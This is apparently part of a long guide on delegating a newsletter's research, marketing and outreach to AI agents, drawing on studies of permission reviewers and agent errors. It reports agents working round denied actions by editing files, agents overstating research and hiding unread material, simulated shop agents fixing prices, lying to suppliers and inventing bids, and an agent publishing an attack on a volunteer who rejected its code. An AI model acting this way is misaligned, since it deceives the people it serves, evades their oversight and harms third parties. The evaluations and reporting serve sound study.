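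People in Yan's simulation caught about 60 percent of overreach when they saw every action, compared with 13.6 percent in Anthropic's study. Yan's participants had only 18 prompts, written in plain language, and judging them was their only task. The coding testers in Anthropic's study had to spot one dangerous command while working on something else.

The writer's earlier calculation for the weekly issue assumed that her review would catch 60 percent of bad issues. If she caught only 13.6 percent, the review would cost her 10 dollars and prevent 5.44 dollars of expected loss. Her fifteen-minute review should catch more than a glance at a command would, but only if she reads the issue carefully.

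### Why the reviewer's error rates differ

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) found that auto mode let through 81 percent of the unauthorized actions in their test, far more than Anthropic had reported. They gave Claude Code 128 tasks in software operations, such as cleaning up old files. Each request made the user's goal clear but left open which items the agent could touch, how far the effects could spread or how much risk was acceptable. The agent took 253 actions that changed something, and they compared each one with what the user had authorized.

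| Test | What the reviewer faced | Share of bad actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, employees' sessions | 52 real cases of overreach | 17% |
| Anthropic, comparison with testers | Clearly dangerous commands | 11% |
| Apollo Research, for Anthropic | Artificial attacks, after improvements to the reviewer | 7% |
| Ji and colleagues, only actions the reviewer checked | Ambiguous tasks | 70.3% |
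| Ji and colleagues, all actions | Ambiguous tasks | 81.0% |

Some of the gap comes from actions that the reviewer never saw. In Ji and colleagues' test, 36.8 percent of the changes were edits to files in the project folder, which auto mode allows without a check. When an agent couldn't delete something with the usual command, it sometimes edited a file to get the same result. This was still possible in a version from the autumn. *Shall We Approve?* (2026), which reproduced several approval systems, notes that file operations Claude Code already allows in the working folder still skip the reviewer.

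Most of the gap remains even among the actions that the reviewer did check, probably because the tasks were ambiguous. Anthropic examined its own misses and found that the reviewer had usually identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as permission. A user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed change, for example, hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Ji and colleagues built their whole test from requests like that. Their tasks also produced a false alarm rate of 31.9 percent, compared with Anthropic's 0.4 percent.

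Anthropic's 17 percent comes from only 52 cases, which Anthropic picked because an employee had denied the action or somebody had flagged it later. With so few cases, the true rate for actions of that kind could plausibly be anywhere from about 10 to 30 percent. Ji and colleagues describe the 17 percent as a rate on production traffic, but only the false alarm rate comes from ordinary use, in a sample of 10,000 tool calls.

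Ji and colleagues seem right that their result reflects a different workload and doesn't contradict Anthropic's. Their tasks are deliberately difficult, and Anthropic has improved the reviewer since April, so 81 percent isn't an estimate for everyday use today. But a personal agent gets many vague requests. "Sort out the sponsors this week" could mean writing to them or offering them a discount.

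### What software practitioners say they do

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners about permission prompts and then surveyed 115 others, of whom 107 answered the questions on permissions. Just under half of the 107 said they read requests carefully, a third said they skimmed them, and a fifth said they approved by default. One interviewee said that clicking something every ten seconds defeats the purpose of working faster.

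People reported reading requests more closely when an action could do damage or was unexpected. About three quarters gave more attention to requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. 61.7 percent said they would never allow access to sensitive data, and 58.9 percent said they would never allow access to email or other personal information.

The respondents volunteered and described their own behaviour, so the reported share who read carefully is probably too high. They may also apply their firm boundaries less strictly in practice. In Yan's simulation, which used different people, only 10 of 35 chose "never" for private information. Users who keep a boundary only in their heads have to remember it each time a prompt appears.

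The scope of a refusal can also be unclear. In the interviews, one developer described denying several requests from OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, which then stopped asking but continued the work in another way. The developer couldn't tell whether it had respected the refusals. Agents normally look for another route after a denial, so Salerno and colleagues suggest letting users specify whether they are refusing one action or ruling out a whole approach.

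Yan suggests that after a user approves several messages to the same person, the software could propose a rule allowing such messages, which the user would have to confirm. Salerno and colleagues disagree somewhat, warning that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or a deadline rather than a preference. Asking for confirmation helps, but a tired user can confirm a bad rule as easily as a bad email. The writer would do better to change her rules at a set time, while looking at her tally of errors, than in the middle of a batch of prompts.

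### Rules for the newsletter agent

If the writer had to approve everything the agent reads, posts or emails, she would get 335 prompts a week. Yan's participants took roughly eight seconds per prompt, and at that pace she would spend about 45 minutes a week on approvals. She could probably spare the time, but after a few hundred prompts about web pages she might not notice one about a sponsor.

Under her starting levels, the readings already need no approval. That leaves five posts, occasional budget changes and fifty emails, which all come up for approval on Tuesday at ten. After about fifty prompts in a row, the coding testers were catching only one dangerous command in twenty.

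So she has the outreach program show the emails in five groups of ten. Each screen shows the shared text once, then the recipients and the sentences that differ for each one. Every box starts unticked, and the program sends only the emails she ticks. She also gets one prompt for each post and at most one for a budget proposal, which makes no more than eleven prompts a week in total.

None of these studies tested grouped emails, and fewer prompts may not make her stricter. In Yan's study, people with an automatic reviewer got only ten prompts, seven of them about overreach, but blocked no more than people who got eighteen. She should therefore rely on her own refusals as little as possible. For each "ask" rule, she looks for requests she would always refuse and has the program block them.

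| Action | Rule | What enforces it | Prompts a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open listed sources, save notes | Allow | Website filter and a single notes folder | 0 |
| Pause an advertisement | Allow, then report | Advertising connection | 0 |
| Publish a social post | Ask | Publishing program | 5 |
| Send outreach emails | Ask, in groups of ten | Outreach program | 5 |
| Raise the advertising budget | Ask, once a week at most | She loads the prepaid card herself | Up to 1 |
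| Send a reply to a complaint | Block; the agent only drafts | No permission to send | 0 |
| Email anyone off the list or already contacted, attach a file, quote a price | Block | Checks in the outreach program | 0 |
| Delete mail, buy anything else, change these rules | Block | No access | 0 |

Most of these blocks need no judgement from a model, because the program can compare an address with a list or check whether an email has an attachment. Prices are harder to catch. The program can hold any email with a currency sign or the word "dollars", but an offer of "half our usual rate" would get through, so she still has to look for promises when she reads.

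The ambiguous tasks in Ji and colleagues' test suggest another precaution. If the program sent emails from a folder the agent could edit, the agent could change an email after she had approved it, without making a call to send. The program therefore keeps its own copy of the approved text on her laptop and sends only that copy. The list of permitted recipients is also on her laptop, and only she can add to it.

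The program writes the prompts from the actual email or post and leaves out the agent's reasons for sending it. A useful prompt shows the recipient, the exact words, and a reminder that she can't take the email back. It also repeats the permission she wrote for the job, which lets the agent contact podcast hosts and possible sponsors but not mention prices. She can then check whether she requested the action as well as whether it looks helpful, because an unrequested action can look helpful, as the travel insurance did in Yan's study.

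When she refuses an email, she can choose between "not this email" and "don't contact this person". The program remembers the second choice and blocks any later email to that person, however the agent words it. If she doesn't answer by the end of the day, the program treats the request as refused. This may delay a good pitch by a week, but it prevents an email about a host's latest episode from going out after a newer one has appeared.

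She could add an automatic reviewer to look for promises that the program's simple checks miss. She would give it her written permission and the finished email, but not the agent's reasons. It could hold an email back but not approve one for her. Even if it missed most of the ambiguous cases, she would be no worse off, as long as she didn't read less carefully because of it.

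## Delegating research

Research is usually the first job to hand over because an agent can do it with read-only access and a folder for notes. The writer's agent reads 280 pages a week and saves notes on them. Her rules let it do both without asking, so none of her weekly permission prompts concerns research. A mistake stays in the notes folder until she uses it in a post, an email or the weekly issue.

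But a wrong note is harder to notice than a badly addressed email, which bounces. A false figure is filed with a link beside it, just like a correct one. So she spends most of her effort wording the assignment and checking a few of the results.

### What read-only research leaves exposed

Dots' unprompted research is also read-only. It can draw on any connected source the user has permitted and save private notes, according to OpenAI's help page, as quoted by Search Engine Journal. Scheduled checks follow different rules, so a task set for 7 a.m. may not have the same limits.

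Read-only access doesn't protect privacy. A Dot can read a connected mailbox, calendar or Google Drive, and OpenAI also offers plugins for health and financial information. Disconnecting an app stops the Dot from reading it but doesn't erase what the Dot has already saved.

The notes can also carry errors into later work. If a Dot misreads a sponsor's email in October and saves the wrong price, it may put that price in a draft in December. The user can't open the individual memory to see where the price came from. A sentence planted on a web page can get into the notes in the same way.

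The newsletter writer avoids much of this because her agent reads only public pages when it does research, and her notes are text files. If she finds an error in a note, she can edit the file to correct it.

### What research agents get wrong

Dead links are the easiest errors to catch. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested links that ten models, mostly from 2025 or earlier, gave in response to 100 research questions. Depending on the model, 5 to 18 percent of links didn't open. Between 3 and 13 percent of all links also had no copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, so the model had probably invented them. A real page that the archive never saved would also count as invented. The two "deep research" agents, which search in many steps and write long reports, invented 10.7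 percent of their links, compared with 4.8 percent for models with ordinary web search.

In a second test, Rao and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro a link checker and let them correct their own answers. Confirmed dead links fell below 1 percent, although the checker couldn't classify 10 to 20 percent of links, often because of paywalls or blocking.

A working link may still lead to a page that doesn't support the claim. In *Cited but Not Verified* (2026), Onweller, Lumer and colleagues ran 14 models on 130 research questions, fetched the cited pages and used a language model to compare each claim with its source. For the eleven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94 percent of links worked and at least 80 percent led to a page on the right topic, but the pages supported 39 to 77 percent of the claims.

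The true figures may be somewhat higher. The judge counted a claim as unsupported whenever the judge was uncertain, and if a passage ended with a single citation, the software applied that citation to all the uncited sentences before it. But under the same method, the share of supported claims fell steeply as the agents searched more. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit from 2 tool calls to 150, it fell from 79 to 17 percent for GPT-5.4 and from 80 to 58 percent for Claude Opus 4.6.

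The best evidence on newer models is about a subtler error, drawing conclusions that go further than the sources. In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) took the main conclusions from reports by seven systems and searched the cited documents for evidence for and against them. A model then scored each conclusion from 1 (faithful) to 5, with 3 or more counting as a material overstatement. Across four sets of questions, 25 to 27 percent of conclusions from GPT-5.6 Sol were materially overstated, compared with 45 to 54 percent from Claude Opus 5.5 and 85 to 93 percent from Gemini Deep Research.

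These shares may also be too high, because a human annotator who checked scores of 3 or more agreed with only 62 percent of those checked. The pattern is easy to recognise. A source reports a result under certain conditions, and the agent leaves them out. Questions that ask which of two options is better seem to encourage this, since the agent has to defend a choice.

The agents probably overstate claims partly because they hardly read their sources. GPT-5.6 Luna opened 19 percent of the pages it cited and Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2 percent, and they relied on search snippets for the rest. Singha Roy and colleagues then gave both models the full documents and told them to match the strength of each claim to the evidence. Material overstatements fell from 29 to 12 percent for Luna and from 61 to 25 percent for Sonnet. Either change alone had a much smaller effect.

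Agents also do much better with one document at a time. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) examined three open-source research systems in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*. In these systems, several agents pass notes to one another. The researchers counted a sentence as a mistake if the agent's own input didn't support it or it lacked a necessary citation. In one system, GPT-5 nano summarised single pages and made mistakes in 0.9 percent of sampled sentences. The larger GPT-5 mini, which wrote chapters from many notes, made mistakes in 61.6 percent. The automatic labels matched human labels only 76 percent of the time, but the gap is too large for that to explain.

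This is good news for the morning run, in which a program opens each page and the model summarises it separately. The writer should be more suspicious of a summary of the whole week. Hirsch and colleagues modestly improved one system's citations by passing on original excerpts instead of rewritten notes and telling its final writer to avoid uncited material.

### What they leave out

A report can omit the most important fact even if every claim in it is correct. In *DRBench Pro*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) measured such omissions in reports by 16 agents on 144 questions. For each question, they built a tree of linked Wikipedia facts, about 300 on average, but showed the agent only the question. A model then checked which facts the report covered. The final score combines how many directions a report covers with how far it follows each one. Claude Opus 5 scored highest, at 57 percent,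 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 48 percent.

The scores are better for comparing agents than for estimating what the writer will miss. Nobody had asked for those 300 facts, and a good short report would leave out many of them, so the best reports weren't necessarily missing 43 percent of what a reader needed.

Agents also omit things the user requested. *LifeSearch* (2026), a test of everyday research tasks with about 20 requirements each, found fluent reports that lacked requested figures, dates or sources. Some used current data when the question specified an earlier period. GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes asked a follow-up question instead of doing the research, and since nobody was there to answer, the run could end without a report.

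An agent's closing message may not mention what the agent left unread. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), which tested coding agents, describes a security audit in which GPT-5.6 Terra opened 75 of 100 files. Its summary listed the areas it had covered but not the 25 files it hadn't opened. An agent asked to read forty web pages could likewise skip some without saying so.

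### Writing the assignment

The writer asks her agent, "Which of these forty publications announced a change in sponsorship prices between 1 and 7 March?" She can check the answer, and the dates exclude last year's prices. "What's new in my field?" would be a poor research assignment because the agent could stop anywhere and claim to have answered it.

She then says which sources count. A price must come from the publication's own rate page or announcement. If the agent finds an article about the change, it has to follow it to the original.

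Each claim needs a link and the exact passage that supports it. An ordinary program can look for that passage in a saved copy of the page and reject the claim if it isn't there. This is an easy way to catch invented quotations. The program can't detect when a real quotation doesn't support the claim, but the user can read the supplied passage in seconds and decide.

The agent also has to keep what it found apart from what it concluded. One of its notes might look like this:

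| Part of the note | Content |
|---|---|
| Finding | A newsletter raised the price of one advertisement from 400 to 450 dollars |
| Link | The newsletter's rate page, read on 3 March |
| Passage | "From 2 March, a single placement costs $450 (previously $400)." |
| Inference | Prices in this field may be rising |
| Limits | One newsletter; two others with rate pages made no change |

If the agent's notes separate what a newsletter reported from what the agent inferred, the writer can trace an inference such as "prices are rising" to that single newsletter, even when the agent later reuses only the inference. Without that separation, the next draft could present the inference as fact.

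Finally, she tells the agent that if the question is unclear, it should choose the narrower reading, say so in the note and carry on. It should also list any page it couldn't open and any part of the question it couldn't answer.

### When nothing has changed

A monitoring job such as Muse's ticket monitor can stop without anyone noticing, because it spends most of its time finding nothing.

If the writer's agent watches for price changes and finds one on 10 percent of days, it will report nothing for a whole week 48 percent of the time ($0.9^7$) even when it is working. She would have to wait 29 days without a report before the chance of a working agent staying silent that long fell below 5 percent.

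The scheduling software's daily page count removes most of that wait, as long as it arrives even when nothing has changed. It should also give the time of the run, the result, and the names of any pages that failed. The writer also needs an alarm outside the agent, such as a reminder that goes off if no report has arrived by half past seven.

OpenAI's app now shows users what a Dot is watching in the background, along with recent results. Users can check the list of watched items to confirm that a task exists, but they need a dated result to confirm that it ran.

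A page that opens can still be useless, because the agent may have received a login screen or a cookie notice. So the report should include the date of the newest item on each page. The writer can also add a page of her own to the price monitor and occasionally change that page. If the next report doesn't include the change, she knows the monitor is broken.

### Checking by sample

The writer decided earlier that checking every research note would take more work than it saved. Checking a random sample takes less work and lets her estimate the error rate, which she can't do just by thinking about the task.

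If a share $p$ of claims is wrong and she checks $n$ of them at random, the chance of finding at least one error is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If 5 percent of claims are wrong, she has about a 79 percent chance of finding at least one error in 30 checks. If all 30 are clean, she can be 95 percent confident that the error rate is below roughly 10 percent, since solving $(1-p)^{30}=0.05$ gives 9.5 percent. Dividing 3 by the number of clean checks gives approximately the same limit. To bring the limit below 5 percent, she would need 59 clean checks.

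This assumes that she recognises every wrong claim she looks at. If she catches only 60 percent of them, her chance of finding at least one falls from 79 to 60 percent, and 30 clean checks rule out only error rates above about 16 percent. She learns more by reading 30 claims carefully than by glancing at 50.

The sample also has to be random. The first 30 claims in the folder would all come from Monday, and she would miss a problem that started on Thursday. A program can pick 30 at random from the whole week. The result still applies only to that week's notes, because a new model version or a redesigned website could change the rate the next week.

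For each claim, she can record one of the citation-checking labels from *CompareDR* (2026), a test that compares research reports: supported, partly supported, contradicted, insufficient material or not cited. A page that won't load counts as insufficient material, not as a contradiction. *CompareDR* assesses the citation separately from the truth of the claim, because a page can support a false claim.

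She might want another model to do the checking. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) tested eight models as citation checkers. When judging whether a source supported a claim, they scored between 0.65 and 0.75 on F1, a measure that is 1 for a perfect judge and falls with missed cases and false alarms. The test was deliberately hard, with only 18 percent of citations fully supporting their claims, so a model might do better on her notes. She could reasonably use one to pick out extra claims to read, but she shouldn't count its approval as her own check.

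Even a large sample of the agent's claims can't reveal omissions, because it contains only what the agent wrote. To look for omissions, she has to start from the sources. She picks some pages at random, lists what she would have noted, and only then opens the agent's notes to compare. For stories outside her forty sources, she needs a separate list of those she heard about elsewhere.

Checking a sample is also an unreliable way to catch a single serious error. If she checks 30 of 300 claims, she has a 90 percent chance of missing any particular false claim. She therefore checks every claim that could lose her a sponsor, lead to a legal complaint or mislead 4,000 subscribers.

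### One week of newsletter research

In the first week of March, the program schedules 280 pages, 40 a day. On Thursday its report lists only 39, because a blog now requires a login. The writer finds a replacement that evening, so only one page is missed and the week's total is 279. The passage check rejects 12 of the 312 claims, leaving 300.

She draws 30 at random and checks each for about a minute and a half, or 45 minutes in all. Twenty-eight are fine. One is only partly supported, because the page says that sponsorship prices fell for small podcasts in one quarter, while the note says that podcast sponsorship is getting cheaper. The other swaps the old and new prices.

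Two errors in 30 is 6.7 percent, which would mean about 20 bad claims among the 300. But the sample is small, so the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 1 to 22 percent. She corrects both notes and tells the agent to keep the group, place and period in every finding. Drawing new samples until one came out clean would be a mistake.

Eight of the 300 claims are going into the weekly issue. If 5 percent of claims are wrong and the errors are independent, there is a 34 percent chance that at least one of the eight is wrong, so she checks them all. This takes 12 of the 15 minutes she already allows for reviewing the issue. One claim says that a sponsor has stopped paying its writers. The linked page does say so, but it is an anonymous post and she can't find a second source, so she leaves the claim out.

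Then she spends half an hour reading ten of the 279 pages, chosen at random. She would have noted 14 things, and the agent noted 11 of them. Two of the three it missed don't matter, but the third is that a podcast on her outreach list has closed. She also looks in the notes for five stories that readers told her about that week. Four are there, and the fifth appeared only on a site she doesn't follow.

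The three checks take 87 minutes. Reading every page herself, at three minutes each, would have taken 14 hours. If the results are similar over the next few weeks, she can reduce the sample to ten claims a week and combine the results, but she still has to check every claim that goes into the issue.

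## Delegating marketing

The newsletter writer can use her research notes to decide who should hear about the newsletter, what to tell them and how much to spend. Her agent will suggest an answer to any of these questions, so she might be tempted to cover them all with one instruction, such as "get me more subscribers for 20 dollars a day".

That would leave five decisions to the agent: the audience, the message, the offer, the test comparing versions, and the budget. She can delegate part of each, but she has to settle something herself first.

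| Decision | What the agent can do well | What she fixes beforehand | How a bad result shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audience | Sort podcasts and sponsors by subject, suggest groups she has overlooked | Which readers she wants | People click but don't subscribe, or soon leave |
| Message | Write many versions of a text | The facts an ad may state | A claim she can't support, or ads that all sound alike |
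| Offer | Compare what similar newsletters charge | Her lowest price and what she can deliver | A sale at a loss, or a promise she can't keep |
| Test | Suggest what to compare | The measure and the end date | A "winner" after a handful of clicks |
| Budget | Propose how to divide the money | The cap and the largest single change | Most of the money goes to one ad, with little to show for it |

The agent probably saves her the most time on the message, because it can write twenty versions while she writes one. The offer needs the firmest limits, because if the agent promises a sponsor a free second placement, she has to provide it or break her word.

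### Field experiments with real audiences

Much of the evidence on AI marketing comes from companies that sell it, but *Collaborating with AI Agents* (Ju and Aral, 2025) reports a large academic experiment. The researchers randomly assigned 2,234 people in the United States to work with either another person or an AI agent on advertisements for a think tank's annual report. Each team had 40 minutes. The agent ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. It could chat, edit the text, and choose or generate images, but only a human could submit an ad. The teams produced 11,024 ads, which 1,168 other people rated.

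People who worked with the agent submitted 50 percent more ads each. Raters scored their text about a third of a point higher on a seven-point scale and their images 0.14 points lower. The texts were also more alike, especially when people left more of the writing to the agent.

The 50 percent figure is per person, and a human team has two people. According to *Personality pairing improves human-AI collaboration* (2025), a companion paper, the 1,258 people with an AI partner made 7,266 ads, or about 5.8 each. The human pairs made the other 3,758, or between seven and eight per pair. The agent therefore replaced only part of a second person's output. Nobody in the experiment worked alone, so it can't show how much the agent would add to what the writer already does by herself.

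Ju and Aral then ran about 2,000 of the ads on the social network X in January and February 2025. X showed them 4.9 million times, and users clicked 7,546 times. The average click rate was 0.14 percent, and the average click cost $7.53. Ads from the two kinds of team performed about equally. The estimates are consistent with a click rate up to about 6 percent lower or 4 percent higher with the agent, and a cost per click up to about 4 percent lower or 7 percent higher.

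Each extra point for text quality went with a click rate about 3.5 percent higher. Each extra point for image quality went with a cost per click about 2.4 percent lower, though that result is weaker and could be due to chance. These results give the writer some reason to let the agent draft the text and to choose the images herself, although image models have improved since 2024.

*Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing* (2026) reports larger gains from testing many versions at once. In three field studies, companies sent out some messages refined by a language model and others written by people. The best AI-refined version beat the best human one by 45.1 percent in the main study, 46.7 percent in a push-notification campaign and 36.2 percent in a second email campaign.

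Part of this lead probably comes from having more attempts. The second email campaign had 25 AI-refined versions and only 7 human ones. If one person had written all 32, there would still have been about a 78 percent chance that the best was among those 25. But producing 25 decent versions cheaply is an advantage for a company that can test them. The two additional campaigns had samples of 2.7 and 2.1 million, and according to the paper, its approach may not work for smaller advertisers. If the writer tested 32 subject lines on her 4,000 subscribers, each would go to 125 people.

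Agents can also help to run a campaign. *HOBA* (2026) describes a system in which GPT-4o sets the bidding strategy once an hour, and faster conventional programs place the bids. Its developers tested it on 4,982 campaigns on a major advertising platform in December 2025. The share of spending that went to campaigns within their target cost per new customer rose from 90.0 to 93.2 percent. This is a useful improvement, though the developers measured it themselves. Almost 7 percent of the spending still went to campaigns that missed their target, so advertisers who set a target cost also need a spending cap.

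### One number to raise

Clicks, opens and cost per customer are easy to measure, but they don't show whether an ad is true. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) studied what happens when developers train a model only to win over an audience.

El and Zou used two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. For each of 1,024 real product descriptions, the model acting as the seller wrote competing sales pitches. Another model, playing 20 customers with different personalities, chose between the pitches and gave reasons. The researchers then trained the seller on the winning pitches. In a second version, the seller also learned to predict the customers' reasons. El and Zou repeated the procedure with election messages and with social media posts about news stories. Finally, they had GPT-4o check for false claims in the models' messages about new products, candidates and stories.

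The table shows the results of the second version. An untrained model competing against itself would win 50 percent of the time.

| Task | Model | Contests won against its untrained self | False claims before training | False claims after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
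| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

El and Zou told the models to stay truthful. One product was a protective watch case, and the untrained model's pitch didn't mention the material. After training on winning pitches, the model mentioned "high-quality materials". After training on the customers' reasons as well, it described soft silicone, which wasn't in the product description.

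The paper's summary pairs a 6.3 percent increase in sales with a 14.0 percent rise in deceptive marketing, which makes the sales result sound stronger than it is. The 6.3 percent comes from the first version of the training and means that Llama won 56.3 percent of its contests. The 14.0 percent comes from the second version. If each of the 1,024 test products got one pitch, it amounts to about 27 false pitches instead of 23, a difference that could easily be chance. For Qwen's social media posts, the same arithmetic gives about 49 false posts instead of 17, which is hard to explain by chance. Llama's posts became more accurate while winning more often, so winning an audience doesn't always require more false claims.

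The training used software to simulate every customer, voter and reader. El and Zou checked one result with people, who preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions to the untrained model's in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2 percent). The gain in persuasion seems to carry over to real readers.

The writer won't retrain a model, but if her agent saves her most-clicked ads and imitates them the following week, it also selects for whatever attracted the clicks, true or not. El and Zou didn't test that kind of selection, so it is unclear how quickly her ads would drift.

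Agents with no extra training can also break rules to meet a target. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) tests whether agents knowingly break a restriction to improve a performance figure when nobody has attacked them or asked them to cheat. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) includes a control case with little pressure, in which an agent noticed that its goal conflicted with a safety rule and refused to continue. The writer should therefore test her agent's written limits while it has a target to meet, because an agent that follows them under little pressure may not do so under more.

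### Shops run by agents

Running a shop involves most of the same decisions. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes how Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small automated shop, with real goods and money, in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop lost money, partly because employees talked Claude into selling them tungsten cubes well below cost.

A second *Project Vend* post from Anthropic (2025) reports much better results with newer models. The agent could now see what it had paid for each item, and it rarely had a week with a loss. Anthropic also added a second agent as a manager to set targets, such as selling 100 items in a week or making no sale at a loss. Discounts fell by about 80 percent, and the number of free items halved. But the manager approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. It also tripled refunds and doubled store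 credits, which cost the shop the entire sale and would not have appeared in a weekly report on discounts alone.

Anthropic thinks the shop may have made money despite the manager. One of the changes that helped most was requiring the agent to look up both the price and the delivery date before quoting either. The agent also could not pay for anything, so it had to buy stock through a human. Anthropic changed the model, tools and instructions in the same period, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

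Reporters saw a different weakness in April 2026 at Andon Market, a San Francisco boutique run by an agent called Luna. Luna chooses the products and prices, according to Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026), while people greet customers and restock the shelves, according to Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026). The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026) describes four copies of a book about mushrooms, two boxes of an imitation Connect Four, many candles and no price tags. These are visitors' impressions, not sales figures, but it is hard to tell which customers the products were meant for.

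Andon Labs, Anthropic's partner in Project Vend, also runs a simulated business called Vending-Bench 2, in which an agent starts with $500 and operates a vending machine for a year. Its score is the money it has at the end. Claude Opus 5 set the record in July 2026 with an average of $11,182 over five runs. Andon Labs estimates that a good human strategy would earn about $63,000, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*.

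The simulation also shows how models treat suppliers, customers and rivals when they are judged only on money. Claude Opus 4.6 formed a cartel to fix prices, Futurism reports. In May 2026, Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported that the newer model fixed prices less often and showed none of the earlier model's deception, but earned less. In June, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reported deception again, this time by Claude Fable 5, which lied to a supplier about a competitor's lower quote. Fable 5 also formed price cartels in 9 of 12 runs of Andon Labs' other business simulations.

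In July, Andon Labs had Claude Opus 5 compete with GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 in a simulated vending competition. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 invented supplier bids, broke agreements with its rivals and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Both articles link the $11,182 record to this contest, but TechFeed explains that Opus 5 set the record in a separate test without rivals. In the contest, Opus 5 made about $7,000, second to Sol's roughly $7,400.

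In this simulation, honesty improved in one model release and worsened in the next. The real shop had almost the opposite problem, because its agent was too generous. This may be because the competing models only had to make more money than the others, while the real shop's customers were Anthropic employees who kept asking for favours. The writer should prepare for both problems by setting a minimum price for sponsors and checking what the agent tells them.

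### The newsletter's 20 dollars a day

At the average prices in Ju and Aral's experiment, the writer's 20 dollars would buy about 1,900 views and fewer than three clicks a day. Her prices may be quite different, but these are good enough for planning.

Suppose someone spends $10 a day on each of two ads, and each gets about nine clicks a week. Even if the ads were equally good, one would get at least five more clicks than the other in about three weeks out of ten. In those weeks, an agent told to raise the click rate would move money to the ad with more clicks.

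She can estimate how many views each ad needs before a comparison means much. If the click rates are $p_1$ and $p_2$, the number of views per ad is roughly

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}.$$

With the two constants, she has an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference and a 5 percent chance of a false alarm when there is none. To detect a 20 percent increase in the click rate, from 0.14 to 0.168 percent, each ad needs about 308,000 views, which would take almost eleven months and cost about $6,500. Detecting a 50 percent increase takes about 56,000 views per ad, or two months.

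She can test only large differences, so she would gain little by letting the agent react quickly. She relies on three limits.

The first is the advertising account's existing prepaid cap of 20 dollars a day, which holds even if the platform treats a daily budget as an average. Each ad also has its own limit of 10 dollars, because with a shared budget, pausing one ad could send all its money to the other.

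The second rule limits the size of a change. Once a week, the agent may propose moving up to 2 dollars a day from one ad to another, and a program rejects anything larger. If she approves a bad proposal, she wastes at most 14 dollars before the next one. Moving all 10 dollars a day at once could waste 70. The rule also slows down good changes, since moving the full amount takes five weeks.

The third is a truthfulness check that doesn't depend on clicks. She keeps a short list of facts with a source for each, such as the number of subscribers and how often the newsletter appears. Every claim in an ad, including any in the picture, must match an entry on the list. The agent has no permission to upload ads, so she compares each new one with the list before uploading it herself. She does this without looking at the results of earlier versions.

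An invented sequence shows why the check has to be separate. The agent writes an ad and then revises it twice to get more clicks:

| Version | Claim | On the fact list? | Clicks per 10,000 views |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | "One email a week" | Yes | 14 |
| Second | "The newsletter professionals trust" | No | 17 |
| Third | "Join 40,000 professionals" | No, she has 4,000 subscribers | 21 |

The third version raises the click rate by half. If it gets the entire budget for 30 days, it brings in about 120 clicks instead of the first version's 80, and the cost per click falls from $7.53 to about $5. Every figure in the advertising account improves, but the false claim is viewed about 57,000 times.

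Counting new subscribers wouldn't expose the problem, since some people may subscribe because they believe the newsletter has 40,000 readers. Clicks and sales can rise together. *AgenticGen* (2026) reports that in a test on TikTok's advertising system, training a video-ad agent mainly on clicks also increased the share of viewers who went on to do what the advertiser wanted.

The writer also treats the check as a condition that every ad must meet. If she had the agent maximise a score that added points for clicks and subtracted points for false claims, a false ad would still score highest if it got enough clicks. Under her rule the second and third versions never run, even though the second is only vague praise. She tests the first version against another true one for two months and doesn't ask the agent to pick a winner until the test ends.

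## Delegating distribution

Suppose an agent drafts fifty outreach emails and five posts for a writer, and no one else has seen them. If she discards them all, she loses only some of her time.

If hosts spend a minute on each email, 2,600 emails a year take up about 43 hours of their time. Her formula for deciding when review is worthwhile includes only her own losses, so an email can look worth sending even when it wastes the recipient's time.

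Once an agent has distributed someone's material, she can't get the copies back, and each one carries her name. In *Blame My AI Agent*, Siegler (2026) describes letting Muse, Dots and Anthropic's Claude Duet sort his mail but rejecting every reply they draft. He wants to know what they are telling people in his name, and he finds reviewing the drafts tedious.

### An attack on a volunteer

In February 2026 an OpenClaw agent named MJ Rathbun proposed a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a popular charting library. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it. The project accepts new code only if a human who understands the changes is involved, according to his post quoted in Daring Fireball's *An OpenClaw AI Agent Wrote and Published a Hit Piece* (2026). The agent then published an 1,100-word attack on him and linked to it under the rejected proposal (Willison, *An AI Agent Published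 a Hit Piece on Me*, 2026). Although MJ Rathbun was a coding agent, any agent with a blog could have done the same.

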